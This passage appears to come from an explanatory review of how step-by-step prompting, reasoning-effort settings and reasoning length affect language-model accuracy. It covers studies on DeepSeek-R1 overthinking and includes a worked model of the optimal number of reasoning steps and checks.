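The instruction added at least 33 points on MATH for two of the models. But the question-only scores look wrong, because the 8-billion-parameter model beat the 32-billion-parameter model from the same series by 27 points on AIME and 22 on MATH.

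The format of the prompt probably explains this. Ge and colleagues used the word "Question", the problem, and then "Answer" for R1-7B and R1-32B. They used the labels "User" and "Assistant" for R1-8B, which DeepSeek built from a Llama model. A prompt that ends in "Answer" can lead a model to answer immediately, and many replies to MATH problems in the question-only condition contained fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning. The instruction may therefore have restored reasoning that the prompt format had suppressed.

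R1-8B, which was apparently already reasoning, gained only four points on MATH when given the instruction. On AIME, it solved 11 of the 30 problems without the instruction and only 1 with it. Ge and colleagues ran the model only once on each problem, always taking the most probable next token, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. But the drop is too large to dismiss as noise, and it suggests that the instruction can interfere with reasoning a model would have done anyway.

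### Setting the effort

OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide to the company's o-series models, advises users not to tell these models to think step by step. It calls the instruction unnecessary and warns that it can make results worse. It also recommends trying a prompt without solved examples first.

The o-series models are now old, and current advice is mostly about reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks. OpenAI's current guide lists levels from "none" to "max", though each model supports only some of them. The guide suggests low effort for work such as drafting and data analysis, and high effort for difficult debugging and planning. It recommends the second-highest level only when a user's own tests show a clear benefit. Users can't turn off reasoning in GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, because neither model supports "none".

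Anthropic's *Steering thinking* recommends choosing the effort level first and adding instructions only if the model still thinks too much or too little. Even at the highest level, Claude may not think about a given request, and at low effort it skips thinking on simple tasks.

Instructions can also affect whether Claude thinks. Anthropic suggests adding "Please think hard before responding" to a message that needs more thought, and "Answer directly without deliberating" to one that doesn't. The second phrase is less dependable, as it did not stop Claude Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic also warns that small changes in wording can matter, and advises users to measure the effect on their own requests.

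For models like these, a step-by-step instruction should matter most at low effort, on problems that look simple but take many steps. In an eight-person coin story, for example, each sentence is easy, so a model might answer without working through the steps. Testing the instruction at each effort level, with stories of different lengths, would show whether this is right.

A 2026 study by Preet and co-authors compared prompting techniques with turning on a model's reasoning setting. According to Ariel and colleagues' summary, the techniques brought small gains, while reasoning added 2.1 to 12.7 points, depending on the model. Prompting can also clarify what a user wants, but for accuracy on a well-defined problem, turning on reasoning seems to be the better place to start.

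### Tasks where deliberation lowers accuracy

Some tasks get harder when a model or a person tries to put the solution into words. In experiments on artificial grammar learning, psychologists show people strings of letters that follow hidden rules, then ask whether new strings follow the same rules. People can often tell which strings fit without being able to state the rules.

*Mind Your Step* (2024) tested language models on this kind of task. According to Ariel and colleagues' review, a chain of thought lowered their accuracy, and lowered it more for strong models than for Llama 3.1 8B, perhaps because the weaker model had less accuracy to lose. In the direct condition, the models were asked for only the answer, so if some of them reasoned anyway, the true harm was larger than the measured harm.

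*Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) compared GPT-4's ratings with people's and found a similar loss. When the prompt ended with "Let's think step-by-step", GPT-4 sometimes gave no reasoning, or gave it only after the rating. A stricter instruction made it give its reasoning before the rating, but its ratings then matched people's less well than they had without reasoning.

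In both cases, there may be no intermediate result to calculate. The model can already choose a reasonable answer without written steps, and writing out an argument can lead it to follow a neater but worse rule instead. This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm, and the evidence comes from models that newer ones have replaced.

### Reasoning that runs too long

A chain of thought can also continue past the point where it helps. In Marjanović, Patel and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), R1's wrong solutions were much longer on average than its correct ones on GSM8K, MATH and AIME problems. This doesn't establish that length causes errors, because harder problems lead to both longer reasoning and more errors. The same pattern would appear even if every extra token helped.

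To hold difficulty constant, Marjanović and colleagues generated 50 solutions to each of the 30 AIME problems and sorted each problem's solutions into five groups by length. Accuracy rose with length and then fell on several problems, and also on average over all 30. Each group held about ten solutions on average, so the curve for any single problem is noisy, but the combined result is harder to attribute to chance.

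The pattern was similar in multiplication. R1 always succeeded with numbers of up to six digits, however much it wrote, and almost always failed with more than twelve. Between seven and eleven digits, accuracy first rose with the length of the reasoning and then dropped considerably. In later tests on mathematics, Qwen3 and gpt-oss also appeared to be most accurate within a certain range of reasoning lengths.

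#### Length as a symptom

Comparing solutions to the same problem controls for difficulty, but attempts still differ by chance in how well they go. Suppose that on one problem, 60% of attempts begin with a good method, take 4,000 tokens and are right 95% of the time. The other 40% begin badly, take 12,000 tokens and are right 30% of the time. Long solutions are then right much less often than short ones, but the extra writing raises overall accuracy from 57% to 69%, assuming that the bad starts would all have failed if stopped at 4,000 tokens.

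Marjanović and colleagues suggest two causes for the decline. R1 sometimes takes a wrong path and keeps trying until it gives up, as in the example above. At other times, it finds the correct answer, checks it, wrongly rejects it, and ends with a different one. Extra writing does harm only in the second case, because R1 would have been right if it had stopped earlier.

Cutting reasoning off at a fixed point is a more direct test. On GSM8K, R1 wrote an average of 1,388 tokens per problem with no limit on its reasoning. Marjanović and colleagues nearly halved the output with little loss of accuracy by stopping it early and asking for the answer. Much of the reasoning was therefore unnecessary on these easy problems, but this doesn't show that it was harmful, because accuracy didn't rise when they cut it.

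An interruption might itself confuse a model and hide such a rise. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) gives some evidence against this from six models and 963 questions. When the researchers kept none of the reasoning and asked for the answer, average accuracy was similar to that with an ordinary direct-answer prompt. They caution that this doesn't show that stopping at every later point is harmless.

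Ge and colleagues used prompts to change the length of a model's reasoning. Given only the question, R1-32B paused to reconsider (with "Wait", for example) an average of 414 times per AIME problem, which looks more like a loop than careful checking. Adding five worked examples reduced this to 2.6 times and raised accuracy from 10.0% to 43.3%. Ge and colleagues take this as evidence that most of the reconsidering was redundant. But the step-by-step instruction alone reduced it to 7.8 times, and accuracy rose by only one problem in 30, so most of the improvement with examples must have come from something other than the drop in reconsidering.

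They also found that accuracy on GSM8K peaked at solutions of two or three steps, and they attribute the decline beyond that to unnecessary steps. Problem difficulty probably matters a great deal here, since accuracy in Zhou and colleagues' tests was lowest on the GSM8K problems that needed five or more steps.

#### How the best length depends on the problem

*When More Is Less* (Wu and co-authors, 2025) gives a reason to expect that step-by-step reasoning has a best length. According to a summary by Ge and colleagues, dividing a problem into more steps makes each step easier but adds more places for an error, and the best number of steps depends on the model's ability and the task's difficulty.

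Suppose, as a made-up example, that a problem takes 24 operations and the model can combine several in one written step. Each step has a 1% risk of error from being written, plus 0.25% times the square of the number of operations in it.

| Operations per step | Written steps | Risk of error per step | Chance that all steps are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 1.25% | 74% |
| 2 | 12 | 2% | 78% |
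| 4 | 6 | 5% | 74% |
| 8 | 3 | 17% | 57% |

In general, if a problem has *T* operations and the model writes *n* equal steps, the expected number of errors is

*an* + *bT*² / *n*

where *a* is the fixed risk per step and *b* is the risk that grows with its size. This is lowest at *n* = *T*√(*b*/*a*), which gives 12 steps here. A problem with twice as many operations needs twice as many steps. A model with a quarter of the size-related risk should write half as many. Writing twice the best number of steps costs only four or five percentage points in this example, so a solution can be well over its best length without much damage.

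Reasoning models spend much of their extra length on checking, which follows a different rule. If a check corrects a wrong answer with probability *r* and spoils a right one with probability *d*, accuracy changes from *A* to

*A*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *A*)*r*

Suppose a check corrects a wrong answer with probability *r* = 20% and spoils a right one with probability *d* = 5%. One check then raises accuracy from 40% to 50% on a hard problem but lowers it from 95% to about 91% on an easy one. Repeated checks move both accuracies towards *r*/(*r* + *d*), or 80%. If the same rates applied to every problem, accuracy would be highest if the model checked hard problems often and easy ones not at all. Real rates surely vary, since a mistake on an easy problem is usually easier to spot.

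This would make a fixed length a poor choice for a mixture of problems. Users can't just specify the right length for each problem, because they may not get it: R1 had difficulty keeping to a token budget stated in the prompt. A hard limit does control length, but it can stop a model before it answers. OpenAI recommends that users new to its reasoning models reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output, because if the limit is too low, they may pay for the reasoning and receive no answer.
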